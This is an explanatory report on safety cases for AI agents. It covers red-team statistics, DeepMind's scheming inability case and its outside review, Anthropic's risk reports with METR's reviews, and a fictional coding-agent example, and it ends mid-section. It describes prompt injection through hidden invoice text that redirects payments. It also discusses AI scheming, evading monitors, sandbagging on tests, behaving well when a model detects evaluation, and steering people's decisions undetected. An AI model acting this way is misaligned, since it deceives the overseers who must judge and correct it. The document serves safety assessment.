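# Safety cases for autonomous AI agents in regulated industries

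## What a safety case is and what a test can prove

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. In the United Kingdom, operators of nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and military equipment write safety cases to show that a system may run, and revise them while it is in service. In the past few years, AI developers and government institutes have begun to adapt the method to AI. It is difficult to apply to AI agents, which are systems that choose and carry out a series of actions through tools, with limited human direction. Much of the evidence about an agent's safety comes from adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. Whether a series of failed attacks shows that an agent is safe enough depends on the claim the result has to support and on the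 reasoning that connects the result to that claim.

The usual definition of a safety case comes from British defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) requires a structured argument and a body of evidence that together make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system "for a given application in a given environment". The application and environment matter because a machine that is safe in one place may be dangerous in another. Contractors must also do engineering work capable of finding counter-evidence, meaning evidence that could refute a safety claim. They must supply diverse evidence, so that an error in one item does not invalidate the whole argument, and review the case after changes so that it remains valid. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the ministry's online guidance, allows a case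 to include factual, historical, analytical and judgmental information as well as test results.

British industries mostly adopted safety cases after disasters. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the nuclear industry adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, and that offshore oil and the railways followed after fatal accidents in the late 1980s. Under the older approach offshore, government wrote detailed rules and inspectors checked that companies obeyed them. This approach worked slowly. Regulators took some eight years to produce the full set of rules under an act of 1971, according to *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011). The rules on well control came last, in 1980, when some of the North Sea's largest fields were already in production. In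 1988 explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded that prescriptive rules encouraged a compliance mentality and were ill-suited to dangers that arise when components interact. He wanted each operator to identify its own hazards and make its safety case to the regulator, and regulations of 1992 barred an installation from operating until the regulator had accepted that case.

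Safety cases are widely used, but their effectiveness is less certain than that suggests. Habli and colleagues favour them but acknowledge that critics find little robust evidence that they work as a way to regulate. They also acknowledge that the method can decay into paperwork, a danger highlighted by the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod. Paterson reports that inspectors later visited about 100 offshore installations, all within the safety case regime, and found uneven maintenance and deteriorating pipes and valves.

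### Claims, arguments and evidence

One common notation for safety cases is claims, arguments, evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement that is either true or false. A stated argument links each claim to the sub-claims that support it, and the lowest sub-claims rest on evidence. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the main alternative, has much the same hierarchy, with goals and strategies in place of claims and arguments.

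In an invented example, a workshop has a hydraulic press with a light curtain, a row of infrared beams, in front of its moving plate. When a hand breaks a beam, the brake stops the plate. The top claim is that the press is acceptably safe for trained operators in that workshop. "Acceptably safe" is too vague to check, so the first step is to replace it with the more exact claim that the press will not seriously injure an operator during normal production. CAE users call this step concretion.

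In the next step, decomposition, the author splits the claim by hazard into two sub-claims, that the plate will not crush a hand and that the frame will not give an electric shock. The split is valid only if those are the only ways the press can seriously injure anyone. A condition that must be true for a step of the argument to hold is called a side-claim, or warrant. It needs its own support, which here comes from a hazard analysis. If the author has forgotten that a hydraulic hose can burst, the top claim may be false even if both sub-claims are true.

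The crushing branch includes a calculation step. If the plate always stops within 0.2 seconds after a hand breaks the beam, and the hand moves at no more than 2 metres per second, the hand travels at most 40 centimetres before the plate stops. The curtain is 50 centimetres from the plate, so the plate stops in time. The figure of 0.2 seconds might come from a test in which an engineer broke the beam 300 times on a press at the factory and never logged a longer stopping time. An evidence incorporation step uses the log to support a narrow claim about what the engineer measured. Because the calculation concerns a different press, in the workshop, a substitution step applies the factory result to that press, with the side-claim that both machines have the same brake in the same condition under the same load.

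*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) allows only these five steps in an argument: concretion, decomposition, calculation, evidence incorporation and substitution. Bloomfield and Rushby come from the engineering of critical systems such as flight controls, and were among the first to propose structured safety cases. They also separate the measured claim, which records what the evidence is, from the useful claim, which states what the evidence means. For the press, the measured claim is "300 stops, none longer than 0.2 seconds" and the useful claim is "this press stops in time". Engineers can infer the second from the first because they have a well-understood theory of brakes. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that such theories are largely missing for AI, and that current evaluations cannot yet go "from something measured to something useful".

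### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a stricter form of CAE called Assurance 2.0. In each step, the sub-claims and the side-claim together should entail the parent claim, so that anyone who accepts them must also accept it. If the author can show only that the parent claim is likely, the step is flagged as inductive and gets extra scrutiny. Reviewers must also be unable to think of any credible new information that would change their judgement, a standard that Bloomfield and Rushby borrow from epistemology and call indefeasibility. The standards are deliberately strict because the two researchers see complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in this work, and a loose argument makes both easier.

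The second element is an organised search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an argument step or a piece of evidence. In the press example, "The brake lining wears, so next year the plate will take longer to stop" is a defeater for the substitution step. The author can refute it, perhaps with a monthly brake test, or change the design. Refuted defeaters stay on file, since a later reviewer may well have the same worry. Reviewers can also build a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is not safe.

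Confidence comes after that. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much a piece of evidence E adds to belief in a claim C, and one of the measures they use, from the statistician I. J. Good, is

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

The fraction compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. If the logging device on the press silently discarded every stop longer than 0.2 seconds, the log would look perfect whether the brake was good or bad. The fraction would then equal 1, its logarithm would be zero, and a clean record would not support the claim. The pair describe the available ways to compute an overall probability for a whole safety case as fairly weak, and useful mainly for matching effort to risk.

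Residual doubts are defeaters that nobody has removed and whose risk the reviewers have assessed and accepted. Assurance 2.0 requires the author to eliminate all but the negligible ones. It is unclear whether any safety case for an AI system could meet this requirement, because so many of its steps would be inductive. Even if a case fell short, a regulator could see from it exactly which steps rest on judgement.

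### Agents and attackers

The controller of the press receives a handful of signals, such as whether a hand has broken a beam and where the plate is. Engineers can list the combinations and work out the correct response to each. They can't do this for an agent that buys supplies for a factory, because it reads emails, web pages and invoices, and anyone who can write to the factory can put text in front of it. The agent also has tools, which are functions that let it act outside the conversation, such as by sending a message, changing a record or placing an order. A person can catch a mistake by software that only gives advice before acting on it, but a bad tool call can move money before anyone notices.

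Frequent change is a further difficulty. A press controller may run the same program for years, but the company that supplies an agent's model may replace it several times a year, and each replacement can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. Under the defence standard's rule on changes, the owner would have to review the safety case every time. This is revalidation, which means showing again that the case holds after the system, its setting or the threat has changed. Engineers cannot rely on reading the design instead, because a model learns its behaviour from examples and, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, it is currently difficult to understand in detail how such a component works. They conclude that developers have to rely on methods that treat the system as a black box, including red teaming, and that these methods "deliver very low confidence".

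Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. The typical attack on an agent is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads so that it acts against its user's wishes. A supplier's invoice might contain a line in white type that tells the purchasing agent to send payment to a new account. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack in response. If a filter blocks the phrase "new account", the attacker will reword the instruction in the next invoice or write it in another language.

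One successful attack proves that the failure can happen. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) classes a failed attack as negative evidence and wants a positive argument alongside it, for instance that the red team was capable enough and had good reason to try hard. Good's measure shows why the team's ability matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak team would report no successes 98% of the time against a secure agent and 90% of the time against an insecure one. The ratio is about 1.1, so the clean report is almost no evidence that the agent is secure. If a strong team would also report no successes 98% of the time against the secure agent but only 10% of the time against the insecure one, the ratio rises to nearly 10, even though its report might be identical to the weak team's.

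### The rule of three

Grant that the team was good, and that it ran n attacks without a single success. Statistics offers a simple bound on how bad the agent could still be. Let p be the unknown probability that any one trial ends in failure, the same for every trial, and let the trials be independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean run becomes. By convention, the upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean run has dropped to 5%:

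(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Take natural logarithms of both sides, and n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if an agent completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about 3/n, or about 1% after 300 trials. The 95% means that if the true probability were higher than the bound, a run with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being safe. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/n.

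An upper bound of 1% per attempt can still leave a large risk, because attackers seldom stop at one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The table gives that chance for an agent whose p equals the upper bound.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure per trial | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, at that bound |
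|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

So 300 failed attacks in a row are compatible with an agent that a persistent attacker would probably beat within a day.

Even these figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that the trials are independent. Red teams often write a few attack templates and reword each many times. If a team uses 10 templates with 30 rewordings each, and all the rewordings of a template succeed or fail together, it has run 10 trials, not 300. The upper bound is then 26%.

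The second assumption is that the trials resemble real use. This is plausible for the press, where an operator's hand breaks whichever beam it happens to meet, but an attacker deliberately looks for gaps in an agent's defences. Suppose that one wording in 100,000 gets through. A tester who draws 300 wordings at random has a 99.7% chance of missing it and reporting a bound of 1%. An attacker who finds that wording, by luck or patient search, can send it every time and share it with others, so the success rate in use may then be close to 100%. The probability p depends on how inputs are chosen as well as on the agent, so it can change even when the agent does not. Running more random trials would tighten the bound for randomly drawn wordings but would not bound the attacker's success rate.

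### Very low failure rates

Even without attackers, testing has a limit that safety engineers have known about for decades. In separate 1993 papers, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that no feasible amount of testing can demonstrate failure rates as low as the most critical software needs. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) restates the argument for AI systems.

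In civil aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the whole working life of all aircraft of one type. Aircraft of a modern type together make 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each over that time, so the tolerable rate is around one failure per billion hours. If a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the best available prediction is that it has about a 50–50 chance of running another n hours without failing.

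The result looks odd beside the rule of three but follows from similar reasoning. Assume a constant failure rate r and treat every value of r as equally plausible before the test. After n clean hours the probability density for r is n × e^(−nr). The chance of surviving m further hours at a given r is e^(−mr), and averaging over all values of r gives

n / (n + m)

A system that has run for n hours without failure has a one in two chance of running another n hours without failure, and a one in eleven chance of running another 10n. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires about a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. Establishing the 95% bound from the rule of three would take three times as long.

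Many safety functions have easier targets. A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 that sets how rigorously engineers must develop a safety function and how rarely it may fail. Bloomfield and Rushby associate levels 1 to 3 of the general industrial standard, IEC 61508, with failure rates somewhere between one in a thousand and one in a million. At one in a thousand, testing looks practical because 3,000 trials without a failure would be enough, but only if the tester draws cases at random from an accurate profile of real use, runs them in an environment that reproduces the real one, and judges every outcome correctly. The tester must also rule out effects that would make the future differ from the past, such as software updates, errors that build up over time and exposure to attack. An agent on the open internet whose supplier replaces the model every few months fails this last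 condition because it is exposed to attack and its software keeps changing.

Aircraft nevertheless fly safely, because nobody certifies them on tests alone. Engineers examine the design until they have good reason to believe that it has few or no faults, and testing then strengthens that belief. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if the engineers are 95% confident beforehand that the system has no faults, n hours of testing without failure justify expecting about 10n more. The engineers don't need to establish confidence in the fleet's whole life before it enters service. The first year might involve only 100,000 hours of operation, which would require 10,000 hours of testing, and each failure-free year then supports a forecast for the next. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the earliest users bear more risk than later ones, but argue that the risk stays tolerable throughout.

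The scheme depends on the prior confidence, which Bloomfield and Rushby think cannot be achieved for AI components at present, because nobody understands their internal workings well enough to rule out faults. Some researchers hope to supply mathematical guarantees instead, but the pair call this effort speculative. They advise placing little trust in the AI and surrounding it with guards, simpler components that check its behaviour as it runs and that engineers can verify by conventional means. For the purchasing agent, a guard might be a few lines of ordinary code that refuse any payment to an account that staff have not approved. The claim that no money goes to a stranger would then rest mainly on the code and the approval process, and the red team's results would have to support only a much weaker claim about the agent.

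This works where someone can write the rule down. A guard that has to check whether an invoice is fraudulent must interpret the same text as the agent, and will probably need its own model. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the same problem in self-driving cars, where a guard often cannot detect other vehicles without machine learning. When the guard uses a model, an attacker has to defeat both models, and the owner has to show that the same attack will not work on both.

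## Two AI developers' safety arguments and what outside reviewers found

Bloomfield and Rushby's advice, to trust the AI little and surround it with guards, suits a company that adds a model to a system it already understands. The companies that train the models have mostly made safety arguments about the model itself, often with a central claim that it could not do serious harm even if it tried. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published such an argument in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has issued risk reports since October 2025 that combine claims about the models' limited ability, their behaviour and the company's safeguards. Outside reviewers have examined both developers' arguments, and their findings show how far test results can support a claim about a model in use.

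### DeepMind's argument from inability

The DeepMind case appears in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), by Mary Phuong and colleagues. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. One branch of the argument is a theory of what harmful scheming requires. A misaligned model would need stealth, the ability to act without its overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. It would also need at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows facts about itself and its deployment, can use them, and looks for more. The other branch uses test results to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. With S for stealth and A for awareness at those levels, the argument runs:

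severe harm requires both S and A

the model lacks S, or it lacks A

therefore the model cannot cause severe harm

The logic is valid, and DeepMind needs to show only that the AI lacks one of the two abilities. It bases the threshold for stealth on an analogy with employees: ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so DeepMind reasons that an AI under comparable oversight would need comparable skill.

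Developers have a good reason to argue that a model is unable to cause harm. If the claim is true, it holds whatever the model's aims are, so they don't have to prove that the model is aligned, meaning that its aims match what they intended. Alignment is harder to prove because a model with hidden aims would have reason to behave well when watched. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks.

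However, the argument stops holding as models improve. DeepMind expected its case to cover immediate successors for about four months. Situational awareness also helps an agent do useful work, and stealth draws on planning and creativity, which customers want. A developer that relies on the absence of these abilities is therefore usually trying to build them into its next model.

DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The stealth tasks involved hiding the traces of an action, getting past an automated monitor, breaking rules over a long task, dealing with patterns of oversight, and steering a person towards a bad decision. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly at hiding traces, evading the monitor and breaking rules over the long task. It did better at steering people's decisions, which current models managed without detection in 35% to 56% of attempts. Most of the awareness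 tests required the model to notice that something in its own set-up blocked its task and then change it, which it did not do reliably. DeepMind concluded that such a model is "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming. It also warned that its human baselines were few and noisy, and called its pass thresholds somewhat arbitrary.

### How the outside review worked

In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They used Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield's own method, so the review was partly a trial of it. DeepMind clarified its top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents.

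The reviewers started with background reading on safety cases. Each then read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down doubts, so that no one's first impression would influence the others. Next, the team examined the case's purpose and scope and checked its structure and logic against the rules of CAE. The members drew up their own model of the system, brainstormed routes to severe harm, and worked out four of them in detail. They then split up to weigh the evidence, search the literature and look for counter-examples, and finished by building counter-cases. Many of their eventual objections had already emerged when they pooled their notes from the first reading. The reviewers say that with closer contact, they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing material.

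Many of the gaps concerned scope. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set a threshold of about a billion dollars in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The top claim ruled out severe harm from a misaligned model by any route, but the reasoning behind it dealt with scheming, a narrower problem. DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm in any case.

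The reviewers' model of the system has eleven components, including memory, tools, permissions, monitors and the people who approve actions. DeepMind's tests exercised only one of them, the language model. The other components can supply abilities that the model lacks. A prompt may tell an agent where it is running, and its memory may collect further details over many sessions. An agent may also combine steps that look harmless individually, so no monitor raises an alarm. Because an agent's abilities depend partly on these other components, a customer that gives the model different tools cannot simply adopt DeepMind's conclusion.

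This undermines the argument that a model is safe if it lacks either ability. A stealthy model may be dangerous without any awareness of its own if its surroundings can supply it, and an aware model may not need stealth if it can talk staff into relaxing their checks. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend showing that both abilities are absent, which makes the developer's safety case harder to establish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after testing there is still a 10% chance that the model has each ability, and that the two chances are independent. The chance that the model has the abilities needed to cause harm is 1% if harm requires both, but 19% if either is enough.

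### Counter-examples to the theory

DeepMind's stealth threshold rests on the premise that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The safety case labels its support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph with an analogy to employees. They looked for counter-examples to the premise and chose two.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, somebody with access to a privileged channel made a bad change that ordinary controls failed to stop, and this required no skill at concealment.

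Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss falls below the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold. Both events were accidents, so neither directly shows that a saboteur would have succeeded under the same oversight. The CrowdStrike outage still gives reason to doubt the premise. If a careless change can reach millions of machines, a deliberate change that looks careless might reach them too, and disguising it would probably not take the skill of the best human saboteurs.

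### Weighing the test results

For each result, the reviewers judged whether the evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, which is the comparison behind Good's measure. They gave their answers in words, on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, because they considered numerical probabilities too subjective and the tests overlapped too much to be combined precisely.

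The reviewers divided the question into three parts. Proxy validity is whether the tasks measure the ability in question. Performance is whether the model really did badly on them. Transfer is whether doing badly on them shows that the model would lack the ability in real use. The table shows how well confirmed the reviewers found each part to be.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
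| The tasks capture the ability (proxy validity) | Moderate | Weak |
| The model did badly on the tasks (performance) | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment (transfer) | Weak | Weak |

Overall, the outside reviewers found moderate confirmation for the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak confirmation for the claims about deployment, which the safety case depends on.

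The stealth tests on hiding traces and evading a monitor gave the best evidence, because a stealthy model should have done better at them. Failure on the long task was weaker evidence, since a model that plans badly would also fail it. Nine of the eleven awareness tasks required the model to realise that it could not finish without editing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Most of the awareness tasks also ran in a single session, so they could not show what a model might learn about its situation over weeks of use.

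The two members who did the weighing found it a useful discipline but found its outputs "not directly useful". In this trial, confirmation theory helped the reviewers find weaknesses in the evidence but did not give them a confidence figure that a decision-maker could use.

### Three counter-cases

Barrett and colleagues wrote three counter-cases, meant only to show that DeepMind had not established its conclusion.

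The main defeater in one counter-case against the use of the tests is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. A model that recognises a test may have a reason to fail it, for example if success would lead the developer to restrict it. The developer could not then tell from the result whether the model was unable or unwilling to pass. This is a particular problem for tests of situational awareness, because recognising a test is a form of situational awareness, so the models most able to fake a failure are the ones the tests are meant to identify.

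The limit this sets can be worked out with Good's fraction. Let q be the probability that a model with the ability would deliberately fail the whole suite. Such a model fails with a probability of at least q, and a model without the ability fails with a probability of at most 1. So

P(fails | lacks the ability) / P(fails | has the ability) ≤ 1/q

If q is 10%, failure on the suite can never favour inability by more than 10 to 1, however many tests the suite contains. If q is 50%, the limit is 2 to 1. Evidence that lowers q would raise the limit. To find it, testers might use techniques designed to draw out hidden abilities, or examine the model's internal workings for signs that it is holding back. DeepMind acknowledged sandbagging as a limitation, but the reviewers found no measures against it in the case. It may have been reasonable to assume a low q for a model of early 2025, but support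 for that assumption would have to come from knowledge of the model beyond its results on the suite.

Another counter-case concerns the human oversight on which the stealth threshold depends. DeepMind did not specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in or who can shut it down. Comparing AI agents to employees is also misleading, because agents work faster, produce more than people can read, and may run as many copies that share the same faults. Reviewers get tired and come to trust a system that has usually been right. DeepMind's own results on steering people's decisions further weaken the assumption that human oversight will work. If models help to write the monitoring software, a misaligned model could also weaken oversight before a more capable successor arrives.

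The last counter-case is that DeepMind assured only the product. Testing one version of a model does not cover the next unless the company controls changes and repeats the tests. Someone must also check the testing apparatus, which can fail in simple ways. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes evaluations in which a misconfiguration connected supposedly isolated models to the internet. The reviewers also wanted evidence that safety staff were competent and that someone had the authority to stop a deployment despite commercial pressure.

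The reviewers judged DeepMind's case by the demanding standard for a real deployment decision, although it was unclear whether the case had supported one or was a piece of research. They also tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, as a check on the confirmation bias of the case's creators. They praised DeepMind for an unusually explicit argument and for publishing its tests, and described the gaps as typical of the field. But DeepMind had listed many of the defeaters itself, including sandbagging and the weakness of oversight for AI, without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why they were acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, defeaters without that analysis do not count as residual doubts, and the case is unfinished.

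### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's reports cover more than scheming. Its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 considers what could happen if AI developers or governments rely heavily on a model, for instance to write critical code. According to Anthropic, such a model might manipulate decisions or insert security flaws because it pursues dangerous goals, either persistently or only in some situations, or because it makes innocent mistakes when the stakes are high. Anthropic's argument therefore covers some accidents that DeepMind's does not.

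The first report in the series was a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the models deployed that summer "very low, but not fully negligible". The full report also shows the appeal of arguing that a model is unable to cause harm. The evidence strongly reassured Anthropic (2025) about harms that would require a model to work reliably for a long time without detection, but less about other harms. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the overall risk from its model Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic did not think these errors posed significant risks at that level of capability, but said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

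In August Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Its *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The next three are that expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that expected harm from misalignment confined to certain contexts is low. The fifth and sixth concern safeguards such as monitoring, sandboxes and code review. The last two are that Anthropic has considered enough threats and that nobody is likely to have deliberately caused misalignment.

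Anthropic rates its safeguards as "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unknown, pervasive misalignment. These ratings show that its argument is weakest on the second danger, where it depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

Four pieces of evidence support that claim. Experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current models' alignment each suggest that hidden, pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately adversarial training and an examination of how Anthropic trained these particular models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". The conclusion is stronger than any one of these findings, which can be legitimate because independent pieces of evidence reinforce one another. Two independent results that each favour a claim by 3 to 1 together favour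 it by 9 to 1. But if both depend on the same kind of behavioural test, and one flaw could spoil both, their combined weight may be little more than 3 to 1.

Such a flaw could arise if models recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, may be more common than the company believes. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could make its own alignment assessment misleading, and earlier models that did the same would have made past experience look reassuring too. Anthropic also lists as limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it thinks and that relevant abilities or tendencies could change suddenly with scale. These possibilities are defeaters for the claims on which the rating most depends.

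Other parts of the report raise similar doubts. The security blog ai.rud.is points out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the company took eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters for dangerous content. On Model 2, a stronger model it had no plans to release, the company was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests no longer detected increases in capability.

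### METR's reviews

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot, with access to non-public material. It found the redactions to the pilot report justified on balance (METR, 2025). For the Opus 4.6 report, it reviewed a version from February and another it received in March, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text to resemble the March version (METR, 2026).

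A sharper disagreement followed the February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Models had reached the top of the available tests, and the case relied on a survey of 16 staff. When METR (2026) published its review in May, it explained that Anthropic had again prepared changes to the public version.

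METR published its review of the August misalignment rating on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the assessment methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

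METR therefore accepted the conclusion while doubting much of the argument for it. In a safety case, the argument determines how long the conclusion will hold. If the low rating had rested on alignment or monitoring, it might have held for a more capable model. A rating that rests on limited ability has to be established again for each new model. The doubt about detection also limits how much the agreement can add. If an assessment would probably have come out "low" whether the risk was low or moderate, Good's fraction is close to 1.

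The review was also relatively lightweight, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the text, but it made no redactions. Its feedback led METR to clarify some wording and make other minor changes, but not to alter its conclusions. The reviewers of the DeepMind case, by contrast, published their criticism without inside information.

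Anthropic has since changed the terms. On 15 October, five days before the review appeared, it announced that it had begun giving six people from METR nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors. The journalist Kanehiro Akinai reported in *Anthropic Gives Six at METR Staff-Level Access* (2026) that the company would not be able to veto publication of their risk analysis. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released on 5 November, drew on extensive non-public data. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so.

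In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report from METR's tests of public models that capabilities relevant to AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. Both trends weaken an argument from inability, because the model gets closer to the dangerous level while the tests meant to detect this become less informative.

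### Starting from hazards

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the research literature on safety cases for advanced AI, which both Anthropic and DeepMind refer to in their safety frameworks. They object that the typical case in this literature is written after development, to argue that the finished model lacks some dangerous property. In established practice, engineers start by working out what could go wrong. They assess how serious and how likely each hazard is, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and control and monitor that risk from early design until the system leaves service. They develop the safety case alongside this work to record and justify it.

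A safety case written at the point of release can easily leave out earlier decisions that affect safety. Manufacturers test aircraft engines against bird strikes, for example, but an engine is safe mainly because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions might include changing the training so that the model learns less about chemical or biological weapons. Managers might also consider, before building a new type of model, whether its reasoning would be harder for people to follow. Feakins and colleagues warn that a case that leaves out such decisions may become "paper safety", a document used to approve what the developer has already decided to do.

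They also point out that AI researchers justify the use of safety cases by their record in nuclear power, aviation and other critical industries. That record doesn't support the practice if the researchers borrow the name and the diagrams but leave out the methods behind them. The diagrams can also be faulty. One published template has evidence attached directly to a claim, with no argument for why it supports the claim. Barrett and colleagues found the same fault in DeepMind's case.

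The criticism fits DeepMind's case better than Anthropic's reports. DeepMind described three threats (sabotage of code, research and decisions) but produced no hazard log or targets for reducing risk. Anthropic starts with threat models, sets out specific pathways to harm, and claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. But its own disclosures support the critics. Tests of a finished model would not necessarily have revealed the April process errors or the eleven-month classifier gap, because both concerned how the company trained, monitored or protected its models.

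Developers can reply that hazard analysis is harder for them than for an engine maker. An engineer chooses the shape and material of a turbine blade, but nobody specifies a model's abilities one by one, and some may appear unexpectedly as models grow. Developers also don't know every way customers will use a general-purpose model. Stealth would be dangerous in many of those uses, so it is sensible to test for it first. But the harm a model could do depends on its tools, its permissions and the people who check its work, and a company that uses the model in its own operations can list these in a way the developer cannot.

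## A safety case for a coding agent at a robot manufacturer

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through an example from a customer's side. RobotCorp, a fictional company, makes robots that share a workspace with people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write product software faster and more cheaply. RobotCorp already has an adequate safety case for code written by people, so its safety team looks only for new dangers from the agent's scheming or mistakes.

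Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield, who had both worked on the review of DeepMind's case, chose Gemini 2.5 to see whether a customer could reuse that case as part of its own. Four team members played the roles of safety expert and decision-maker over 12 weeks. Because the team was trying out a method, it took the safety case only as far as the trial needed, developing one branch in depth and leaving the others as bare claims. It marked all the evidence for the code checks "to be gathered". The draft shows how a customer might build such an argument and where the customer would run into difficulty, but it contains no evidence that the safeguards work.

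### The system and the top claim

RobotCorp vouches for the agent as the company has configured it, meaning its model version, the software that connects it to tools, and its permissions. It also vouches for the checks on the agent's code, the robot features that limit damage from bad code, and the monitoring of the company's other systems. RobotCorp relies on other things without vouching for them, including the Gemini model as supplied, the internet, its own corporate functions and the person making the decision. The team started with a narrower system and widened it because they could not make a safety case for the agent alone.

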